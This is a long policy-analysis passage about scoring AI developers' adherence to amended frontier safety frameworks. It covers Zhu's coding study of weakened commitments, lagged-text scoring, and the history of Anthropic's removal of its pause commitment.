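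Some of this criticism applies to safety frameworks. A scorer who compares texts literally can count a harmless rewording as a broken promise, and an early text may be as vague as xAI's "X%". COMPare's best answer was to publish its coding sheets, so that anyone who disagreed could point to a particular outcome. If a scorer publishes both wordings and the reason for each judgement, developers can likewise point to the judgements they dispute.

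### How AI watchdogs record amendments

Organisations that monitor AI companies already notice amendments as well as breaches, but they combine the two in different ways. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard, Watchtower, that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher divides the cases it has found into three groups, which correspond only partly to the four cells:

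| Gallagher's group | Cases | Place among the four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the rules | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex; Google's updated Deep Think | Depends on how the scorer reads the text in force and what the company tested |
| Ignoring the rules | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Broken under both, if the original text applied to the model |
| Changing the rules | Anthropic's compliance framework and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy | None until a commitment comes due and the scorer can judge the company's conduct |

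The groups separate amendment from breach, which a single adherence score does not. They also show disputes about interpretation that the four cells alone would hide. But a company belongs under "changing the rules" once it weakens a text, whether or not it later does less than the old text required. Anthropic belonged in that group as soon as it dropped its commitment to pause, even if it never released a model that the old policy would have held back.

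Watchtower also can't supply a percentage, because it collects changes and violations and doesn't show how many commitments a company kept. It leaves out cases like xAI's later release of Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49% on MASK, just under the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the dishonesty rate. On that reading, xAI kept the commitment when it released this model, and a tally should count that as well as the earlier breach.

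The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead combines everything into grades. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the retreat.

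Despite this criticism, Anthropic received the highest grades, a B- for its safety framework and a C+ overall. The criticism and the grades are compatible, because a company can weaken its framework and still have a more detailed one than its competitors. But a reader couldn't tell from the grades alone that anything had changed, since Anthropic's overall grade was also a C+ in the previous edition.

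The way the institute calculates grades explains why. For each area, its staff prepare grading sheets that set out the evidence for every indicator. The four indicators for safety frameworks cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and none is specifically about amendments or adherence. Seven outside experts share the areas between them and give each company one grade per area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score.

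Even a severe penalty for weakening a pledge has little effect on that score. If every expert had lowered Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks by a full letter (one point on the institute's scale), the overall score would have fallen by one-sixth of a point, from 2.66 to 2.49. Outsiders can't tell how large the actual penalty was, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views may affect how harshly the experts judge a weakened pledge, but not whether the companies changed their texts. Counting amendments separately would let readers who distrust the grades check the changes for themselves.

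### Scoring against a lagged text

A scorer could also use a lagged text, the version in force a fixed time before the developer acted. With a 90-day lag, an amendment would not affect the score for anything the developer did in the 90 days after it took effect. This works partly like a waiting period for amendments, but the scorer can impose it without the developer's agreement.

The length of the lag matters a great deal. The table applies five lags to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, eight days after the insider amendment:

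| Lag | Date of the text | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 May 2025 | 2.2 | The new insider footnote applies |
| 7 days | 15 May 2025 | 2.2 | The new insider footnote applies |
| 30 days | 22 April 2025 | 2.1 | The old insider footnote applies |
| 90 days | 21 February 2025 | 2.0 | Anthropic's changes of March and May both drop out |
| 1 year | 22 May 2024 | 1.0 | All changes since 2023 drop out |

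With a 30-day or 90-day lag, Anthropic could not have improved its score by changing the footnote when it did. The 90-day lag also goes back to before version 2.1, in which Anthropic recorded its decision to drop the promise to define ASL-4 in advance.

Alternatively, the scorer could use the version in force when training began. This makes practical sense because a developer that starts training a more capable model should already be planning the safeguards it will need. If it cannot provide them in time and weakens the commitment, the old text still counts. But developers don't usually publish when training began, and the date can be ambiguous when a company builds a new model by training an existing one further. A training date also has no clear meaning for duties unrelated to a particular model, such as publishing a report every six months.

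A fixed number of days is easier to apply, but it has weaknesses of its own:

- **It can select a worse text.** Ninety days before xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, the company had only its February draft, with an example in place of a firm limit. The lag would turn a fairly clear breach into an uncertain one. To avoid this, a scorer could apply the lag only to amendments that weaken a commitment and let stricter wording count immediately.
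- **It penalises late corrections.** A developer may discover during final testing that a required test is useless. The lagged text would still demand that test, even if dropping it was the right decision.
- **It can fall several versions behind.** For an action on 15 July 2026, a 90-day lag selects version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, although the company had published three newer versions by then.
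- **It forgets.** A developer that weakens its framework and waits 91 days gets full credit under the weaker text. If it plans its conduct that far ahead, it can still guarantee itself a perfect score.

The last weakness matters less if the purpose is to deter last-minute changes, because the developer has to loosen the rule three months ahead. But a lagged text cannot replace the original, because it misses slow weakening over several years. It works best as an extra comparison for amendments made shortly before a release.

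### Objections to publishing two scores

Two scores may confuse readers who want to know whether a company keeps its word, and "100% or 80%, depending on the text" will not satisfy them. Better wording would partly solve this. If the developer's conduct would have broken the old versions of two commitments, "The developer met all ten commitments in force, two of which it had weakened before the release" is easier to understand than two unexplained percentages.

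Axios's article on the *AI Safety Index* offers some evidence that a general audience can also understand a result and an amendment together. It led with the weakened pledges and then gave the companies' grades, including Anthropic's first place. However, this is a single news story, and it paired a grade with a written finding rather than a second score.

A more serious concern is selective quotation, with the developer advertising its 100% and its critics repeating the 80%. A scorer cannot prevent this, but can make it easier to detect by always printing the two figures together and naming the version behind each. The scorer should also choose the order of the figures before calculating them. Publishing only one score would not remove the incentive to mislead, because it would give one side a number and leave the other without a comparable one. The Nunn-McCurdy Act avoids the problem by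 counting growth over either baseline as a breach, so the Defense Department gains nothing by choosing the more flattering comparison.

Averaging the scores gives 90% in this example, a result that no version of the framework produces. It also treats an amendment as half a broken promise, which would need its own justification.

Finally, scoring against two texts takes more work. How much more depends on the revision, because only commitments that changed materially need a second judgement. Zhu found that when Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, 56 commitments kept the same force and four became weaker, so a scorer would need a second judgement for only those four. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0, 60 of 69 commitments changed materially, so a scorer would have to judge nearly all of them twice, but a complete rewrite is also when a single score leaves out the most.

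## Coding rules for amended provisions

Before scoring conduct against two texts, a scorer has to know which commitments changed between them and in which direction. Zhu developed the most detailed procedure for this in *Silent Revision*, and a tally of kept commitments can use most of the same steps:

1. Collect and date every version of the framework.
2. List the commitments in each version.
3. Match each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one.
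4. Decide whether the change is material.
5. Record the outcome as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added.

### Collecting every version

Zhu built each developer's version list from the developer's own framework pages, then from its announcements, then from captures in the Internet Archive. Zhu accepted third-party trackers as leads to missing versions but not as proof that they existed, and never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering. The final list has 52 entries, of which 43 are framework files and nine are companion documents.

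Zhu stored each retrieved file with a hash, a value computed from the file's contents. If a developer changes a single character, the hash changes, so anyone can check whether they have the file that Zhu coded.

A scorer can use this method to prove that a developer replaced a file without changing its label. Most of the nine replacements were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a surname. Zhu counts two of the nine as material in the text, but the accompanying list puts both material differences in one file, Meta's from March 2025. In that file, Meta narrowed the framework's scope and tied its promise not to release a model to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome".

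### Listing and matching commitments

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment only if its subject is the developer or a named role at the developer. Zhu includes conditional promises but excludes definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests.

To find a commitment's counterpart, the coder looks in the newer version for the passage that covers the same kind of duty and the same object, even if the section number or wording has changed. The coder then searches the newer version for commitments that had no predecessor.

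Coders can easily disagree at this step. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The first coding recorded this promise as removed. Zhu later changed the outcome to weakened, because in version 2 OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. The original code is also defensible, since testing by a chosen evaluator is not the same as government access. The choice doesn't affect Zhu's main totals, which group removals with weakenings, but it does affect a tally of kept commitments, because only a weakened commitment has a new text to score.

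Coders also have to search companion documents. For OpenAI's next revision, these will include its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because the company states that this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices.

### Deciding whether a change is material

Zhu treats a change as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions:

- **Scope:** which models or risks the commitment covers.
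- **Threshold or trigger:** what makes it come due.
- **Actor:** who has to act. In August 2025, for example, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.
- **Obligation strength:** how firmly the developer binds itself.
- **Disclosure scope:** what the developer publishes, and to whom.
- **Consequence:** what the developer must do after a given result.

To compare obligation strength, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

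1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain description of current practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

A move down the ladder is a weakening even if the promised action stays the same. The most debatable choice is to put plain descriptions, such as "we test every model", on the top rung. Zhu reads this example as a standing promise because policy documents usually word promises this way. A lawyer might read it as a report of what the developer currently does. If the developer later wrote "we aim to test every model", Zhu would record a weakening, but the lawyer might record no change.

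Whether dropping an item from a list is a material change depends on how the list is introduced. If a developer promises tests "including" three kinds of attack and later drops one, the change is material, because the developer had committed to all three. If the promise introduced them with "for example" or "such as", dropping one is not material, because they were only illustrations. Zhu notes that this fits a convention for reading legal texts, in which "include" introduces a list that may be incomplete but still covers every item named.

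The people who write safety frameworks may not choose their words as carefully as people who draft laws. In its replacement file of March 2025, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in a definition, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu coded the edit as not material, but another coder could reasonably call it a change of scope.

Zhu codes mixed changes as weakened, which prevents a developer from hiding a loosened requirement behind a tighter one but also raises the number of weakenings. Zhu flagged 54 mixed changes. Excluding them lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment from 75% to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings would lower it to about 58%.

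### Four amendments worked through

The table shows how Zhu coded four amendments. "Announced" means a reader of the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. "Partly announced" means the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but didn't give the direction or substance of the change.

| Amendment | Earlier text | Later text | Zhu's code |
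|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, competitors' releases | No exception | OpenAI "could adjust" its required safeguards | Weakened, announced |
| OpenAI, derived models | Retest after "any non-trivial capability change" | Usually no "additional safety measures" | Weakened, not announced |
| Google DeepMind, research threshold | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Weakened, partly announced |
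| Meta, high-risk models | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Weakened (mixed), announced |

**Competitors' releases.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI (2025) repeated this rule on 7 February 2025.

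About two months later, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added the company's exception for competitors' releases. To use it, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has occurred. It must also judge that adjusting its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

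These conditions limit the exception, but the earlier text had no exception, so the change is clearly a weakening. It is less clear whether OpenAI announced it. Zhu relies on item 11 of the changelog, in which OpenAI says that it will "outline our approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system. A reader could take that to mean the safeguards would stay as they were. OpenAI was more direct in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it said "we may adjust our requirements". Zhu counts announcements as part of a developer's account, so the code is reasonable, but a coder who read only the changelog might choose "partly announced".

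A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI derives from an existing one by distilling it (training another model on its outputs), fine-tuning it (training it further for a purpose) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). If the parent model was below the High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. None of the twelve changelog items mentions this.

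The footnote's earlier counterpart is harder to identify. In the Beta version, OpenAI promised to test copies of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse, and to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. But those copies were for testing, while the footnote concerns models that OpenAI might release. A coder could therefore treat the footnote as an addition, or as a clarification of when the old duty applied.

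The footnote arguably weakens the commitment, partly because it raises the bar from "non-trivial" to "significant", but more because it requires a reason to suspect a change in capabilities before testing. The old text required OpenAI to test a model to find out whether its capabilities had changed. A company that does not test a derived model may never find a reason to suspect that they have.

In September 2025, when Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, it removed "(e.g. 2x)" from the definition of its threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its announcement, the company said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu uses this case to show how a threshold can lose its number.

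Zhu's rules, read literally, though, treat "e.g." as introducing an illustration, and removing an illustration is material only if the rule itself changes. The best reply is that "2x" was the only indication of what "substantially" meant. Without it, Google DeepMind could decide that even a threefold acceleration was not substantial, and an outsider would have no number to cite in disputing that decision.

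The code does not depend on settling this, because Google DeepMind made two other changes to the same sentence. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research. The new one applied only to a model that "has been used" that way, so a model that could accelerate research but had not yet done so would have crossed only the old threshold.

The baseline also changed from "2020-2024 rates" to "historical rates". Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 1.5 units in 2025. Two units a year would be double the 2020-2024 rate but only a third faster than the 2025 rate. If "historical" includes recent years, the threshold becomes harder to reach as progress speeds up.

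**Meta's high-risk models.** In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta promised not to release a model externally if tests showed it would provide significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome. Version 2, published in April 2026, allows Meta to deploy such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta disclosed the change in its changelog.

The headline may exaggerate the difference. Along with "Do not release", version 1.1 told Meta to implement mitigations that would bring the risk down to moderate levels. If Meta could then have released the model, the two versions allow much the same thing. Version 2 also has a stricter standard of proof, since it requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu therefore flagged the change as mixed.

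Before judging any release, a scorer would need to decide whether "Do not release" in version 1.1 is absolute or applies only until the safeguards work. Suppose Meta deployed a high-risk model with well-tested safeguards. Meta would keep the commitment under version 2. Under version 1.1, it would break the commitment if the rule is absolute, but keep it otherwise.

### What the study found

Zhu coded 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments. The table breaks down the 306 that changed materially, including the 230 (75%) that developers weakened, removed or relocated.

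| Revision | Existing commitments that changed materially | Weakened, removed or relocated | Changes not identified (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 (93%) | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 17 (74%) | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 67% |
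| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 71% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 (100%) | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 27 | 17 (63%) | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 | 1 (25%) | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 24 (71%) | No account |

The 75% covers only changes to existing commitments, so it does not show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers also added 173 commitments, and if each addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would be 48% of all material changes. But a new promise to publish a report does not necessarily compensate for the loss of a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

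The last column includes additions and counts the material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account. Under the strict reading, the account must show which commitment or specific group of commitments changed, and in which direction. Under the lenient reading, naming the commitment or its group is enough. For example, Microsoft used to hold a discussion about improving its framework every six months, changed this to at least every twelve, and described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence". This description passes the lenient reading but fails the strict one, because a reader couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

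Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. In those eight, readers could not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%) under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

Longer accounts did not clearly identify more changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified under the strict reading. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to identify more changes, although eight revisions are too few to measure this precisely. A redline shows every edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

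Under the strict reading, developers also failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings missed. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of the change about as often in both cases, but for weakenings they were less likely to make clear whether the provision had become weaker or stronger. The statistical test for the strict gap treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

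A coder should read the rest of the framework before drawing conclusions from a single row, as one of Zhu's main examples shows. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its ability to scale models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zhu matched this to a passage in version 2.0 in which Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and found that the company's account did not mention the change. The new passage is weaker, but as late as version 2.2, Anthropic still promised elsewhere to pause training in some circumstances.

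### How reliable the coding is

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A system based on Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction.

Zhu tested the results in three ways:

- The same model repeated the first coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the existing code.
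- New instances of the model coded those 249 rows again without seeing Zhu's decisions. They disagreed with Zhu on 92 rows, and Zhu changed 37 of them.
- Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows.

Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the fifty-row sample, the two other models scored at least 0.94 against Zhu's codes for whether a change was material, and 0.92 for its outcome. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 for whether the developer had announced it, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

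A tally of kept commitments depends mainly on materiality and outcome, where agreement among the language models was high. But the models come from one family and may share the same misreadings, and they all applied a codebook that Zhu wrote. Their agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but a lawyer or a safety researcher might still reach different codes.

The corrections made in the re-examination lowered the lenient figure from 53% to 30%, but the strict figure only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75%. The 30% should therefore carry less weight than the other two figures.

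Anthropic makes the models that did the coding, and two of the largest revisions were to its own framework. Zhu's results show no obvious favouritism, since the share of weakenings falls to 67% when Anthropic is left out. This is not a proper test, however, because Anthropic's revisions may have contained even more weakenings than the models found.

Another limit is that Zhu traced only twelve of the nineteen pairs of consecutive labelled versions. To score Claude Opus 4, a coder would have to trace two of the missing pairs, versions 2.0 to 2.1 and 2.1 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Zhu had only an English summary of Naver's first framework, which made some old commitments look new. There is also no comparable study of other industries, so nobody can say whether AI developers weaken more commitments, or fail to identify more changes, than, for example, banks revising their risk policies.

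### Joining each change to conduct

Zhu coded documents, not behaviour, so a tally needs these additional fields for each commitment:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Texts | Both wordings, with the version and hash of each file |
| Amendment date | The day the change took effect and the day the public could read it |
| Trigger date | The day the commitment came due, and who determined this |
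| Conduct | What the developer did, with dates |
| Verdict under the text in force | Kept, broken, not due or cannot be determined |
| Verdict under the original text | The same four options, judged separately |
| Evidence | The source for each verdict, and whether it comes from the developer |

Coders should explain each "cannot be determined", because different causes call for different remedies. The developer could publish a missing fact, but more facts will not help if the wording is too vague. Sometimes an amendment ends the measurement that the old text relied on. OpenAI's Beta rule depended on a risk score after safeguards, which the company obtained by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. In version 2 it called that method "flawed" and dropped it, so an outsider may have no score to compare with the old "medium" threshold for a model released since then.

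OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how to fill in the fields. Version 2 requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that Astra might have such capability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

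| Field | Entry for Astra |
|---|---|
| Text in force | Version 2: halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Original text | Beta: develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or below |
| Amendment date | 15 April 2025, 479 days before the earlier trigger date |
| Trigger date | 7 August 2026 (possible) or 1 September 2026 (confirmed), both determined by OpenAI |
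| Conduct | Some Astra training continued under stricter security; many other workloads stayed paused |
| Verdict under the text in force | Cannot be determined from the August statement |
| Verdict under the original text | Cannot be determined |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own statements |

The earlier trigger date fits version 2 better, because OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level. The verdict under version 2 depends on whether the company had specified Critical-level safeguards before it continued work on Astra. In its 18 August statement, OpenAI described strict security requirements but did not say when it had settled them. It also reported a two-week pause in part of its training. If that pause was over by 18 August, it began before OpenAI made its determination about Astra, so a scorer shouldn't simply count it as a response to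 the trigger.

It is uncertain whether the commitment came due under the Beta text. One of the two ways to reach Critical in that version was to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's description of Astra fits that wording. Astra might also have met the Beta definition the other way, which both versions include, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Although the revision mostly loosened commitments, it made this one stricter by lowering the threshold that triggers it. A commitment can therefore come due under the text in force but not under the original.

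In August OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework again. A scorer should fill in the record for Astra using version 2 before coding the next version, so that the new wording does not influence the verdict under version 2.

### Partial credit for weakened promises

A scorer could give partial credit when a developer weakens a commitment and then meets the new version. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that tracks politicians' promises, has a similar rating alongside "Promise Kept" and "Promise Broken". It uses "Compromise" when an official achieves much less than promised but makes significant progress towards the original goal.

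PolitiFact's "Compromise" rating suits politics, where a president may need votes from a legislature that wants something else. An AI developer that amends its own framework usually hasn't had to bargain with anyone. PolitiFact also compares results with the original promise, so an official can't earn a "Compromise" just by announcing a smaller goal. Applied to AI developers, the rating would depend on results, such as what outside testers received, regardless of whether the developer had amended its framework first.

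Turning the rating into a number also requires deciding how much credit a weakened commitment should get, and the framework provides no basis for that decision. The hypothetical developer that weakened two of its ten commitments scores 80% against the original text. It would score 85% if each weakened commitment earned a quarter of a point, 90% with half a point and 95% with three-quarters. Two weeks of testing instead of four might seem to deserve half a point, but there is no obvious fraction for publishing results 19 days late, or for protecting a model against fewer of the company's own employees.

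Partial credit could also reward the amendment itself. Suppose two developers promise testers four weeks and give them two, but only one amends its framework beforehand. If the scorer gives half a point for a weakened promise and none for a broken one, the developer that amended its framework scores higher, although both gave testers the same time. To avoid this, a scorer who uses partial credit against the original text should give the same credit for the same conduct, whether or not the developer changed the wording.

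Counting weakened commitments separately and describing each shortfall works better than using a fraction. For the hypothetical developer, the entry would read, "Two commitments were kept only in weakened form. Testers had two weeks instead of four, and results appeared 19 days after release instead of on the day of release." Readers can then decide how much each shortfall matters.

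## How to count removed, moved and expired commitments

When a developer deletes a commitment, the framework has no new wording to score. A scorer can treat the deleted commitment in four ways:

- Drop it from the count.
- Score it up to the day of its removal.
- Count it as broken.
- Report it in a category of its own.

Suppose a developer starts the year with ten commitments. Eight stay in the framework and come due, and the developer keeps seven of them. On 1 July it removes the remaining two commitments. One was a promise to publish a security summary every quarter, which it had done in March and June. The other was a promise to stop training if a model reached a stated danger level, which no model had reached.

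| Treatment | Kept | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop both | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| Score up to removal | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Count both as broken | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Separate category | 7 | 8 | 88%, with "2 removed" beside it |

Dropping removed commitments looks harmless here only because the developer had published its summaries on time. If it had skipped the summary due in June, the score would still be 7 of 8, because the tally would leave out the breach along with the commitment. Scoring the commitment up to its removal date would give 7 of 9, or 78%.

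Counting a removal as a breach has the opposite fault, since this developer never trained a model past the danger level and so did not break its promise to stop. The rule would also encourage developers to weaken commitments instead of deleting them. A developer that reworded its promise as "we may consider publishing a summary" could meet the new text without publishing anything.

A separate category for removed commitments makes the removals visible, but it doesn't show whether the developer kept those commitments before July. It works best combined with scoring up to the removal date: "The developer kept eight of the nine commitments that came due. It removed two on 1 July, one of which had never come due."

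All of this applies to scoring against the text in force. When scoring against the original text, the scorer keeps checking whether summaries appear in September and December. A developer that continues to publish them voluntarily is still keeping its original promise.

Scorers have to look for removals in the old text, because changelogs often omit them. Zhu found that, of 31 removals in revisions that developers explained, readers could not clearly identify 23 from the developer's explanation. One of those 23 was Anthropic's promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, the only entry on that list was cyber operations.

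### The history of Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-known removed commitment is Anthropic's commitment to pause. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy's protocols.

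The company's September 2023 announcement described a system that "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, which was more guarded than the explicit promise in the policy itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the announcement's sentence as the original commitment.

Version 1.0 also set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests designed to trigger before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next safety level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the risk. What happened next depended on the result:

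- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it continued.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to end a pause by amending the policy, but only after confirming that the model was not close to the next level of risk.

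In October 2024 Anthropic made pausing less central by putting interim measures first. It still promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security, it would pause the training of any other model at least as capable until that security was in place.

A new footnote widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

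Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept a duty to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors, or if every competitor with a highly capable model can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which it could do and still decide against a pause.

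### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

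Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. If it had defined them that way, a tally based on the text in force would still have included the commitment, and Anthropic could have gotten credit for keeping it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought a unilateral pause would probably be counterproductive, because competitors would continue and the evidence of danger would not convince governments.

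He also explained why Anthropic did not wait until a pause was due. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and thought the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day. He also thought the last possible moment for a change could come fairly soon, and that waiting until then might send other companies a worse signal. Jared Kaplan made the commercial side of the same argument when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead".

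One critic replied to Karnofsky that the change was "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims but said he had seen few specifics. Another critic argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing, since its leaders could change the policy whenever they disagreed with it. If so, the pause should never have been counted. But the same reasoning would exclude every commitment that a developer can amend, leaving almost nothing to score.

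GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 and later became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic if it could not provide the safeguards in time:

| Option | Result against version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Keep the commitment and pause | Kept |
| Keep the commitment but use the competitor exception | Kept, if the conditions of the exception applied |
| Drop the commitment and explain why | Removed |

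They preferred the third option because it was more honest than keeping a promise the company would not follow, but they worried that it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. The second and third options could lead to the same conduct, with Anthropic continuing to train while its safeguards fell short of the original standard. A tally that drops removed commitments would not record the third.

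Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026 after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among nine criticisms of the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei called the flexibility necessary and listed costly safety decisions, such as delaying the model Mythos. Those decisions are relevant to whether Anthropic acts responsibly, but they do not show whether it kept a particular commitment.

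A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This resembles the old commitment, but it depends on what the company believes, so outsiders could not tell when it had come due.

### Whether a pause was due before the removal

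If no pause was due before 24 February 2026, Anthropic neither kept nor broke its promise to pause. Three events could have made one due:

| Possible trigger | What Anthropic reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security before it was ready | It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released the model | Cannot be determined |
| A model could automate an entry-level researcher's work | On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not | Not due, on Anthropic's determination |
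| A model needed the undefined ASL-4 safeguards | It was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels" | Not due, on Anthropic's determination |

Outsiders do not know when Opus 4 triggered ASL-3. If that happened during training, before the security was ready, version 1.0 would have required a pause. Under version 2.2, interim measures might have been enough.

The result also depends on how a scorer words the commitment. "Have adequate safeguards or pause" came due with Opus 4, and if Anthropic's security was adequate, the company kept it, which adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. With the same adequate security, "pause if safeguards are inadequate" would not have come due, so neither number would change. A scorer should choose the wording before looking at the conduct and use the same form for every developer.

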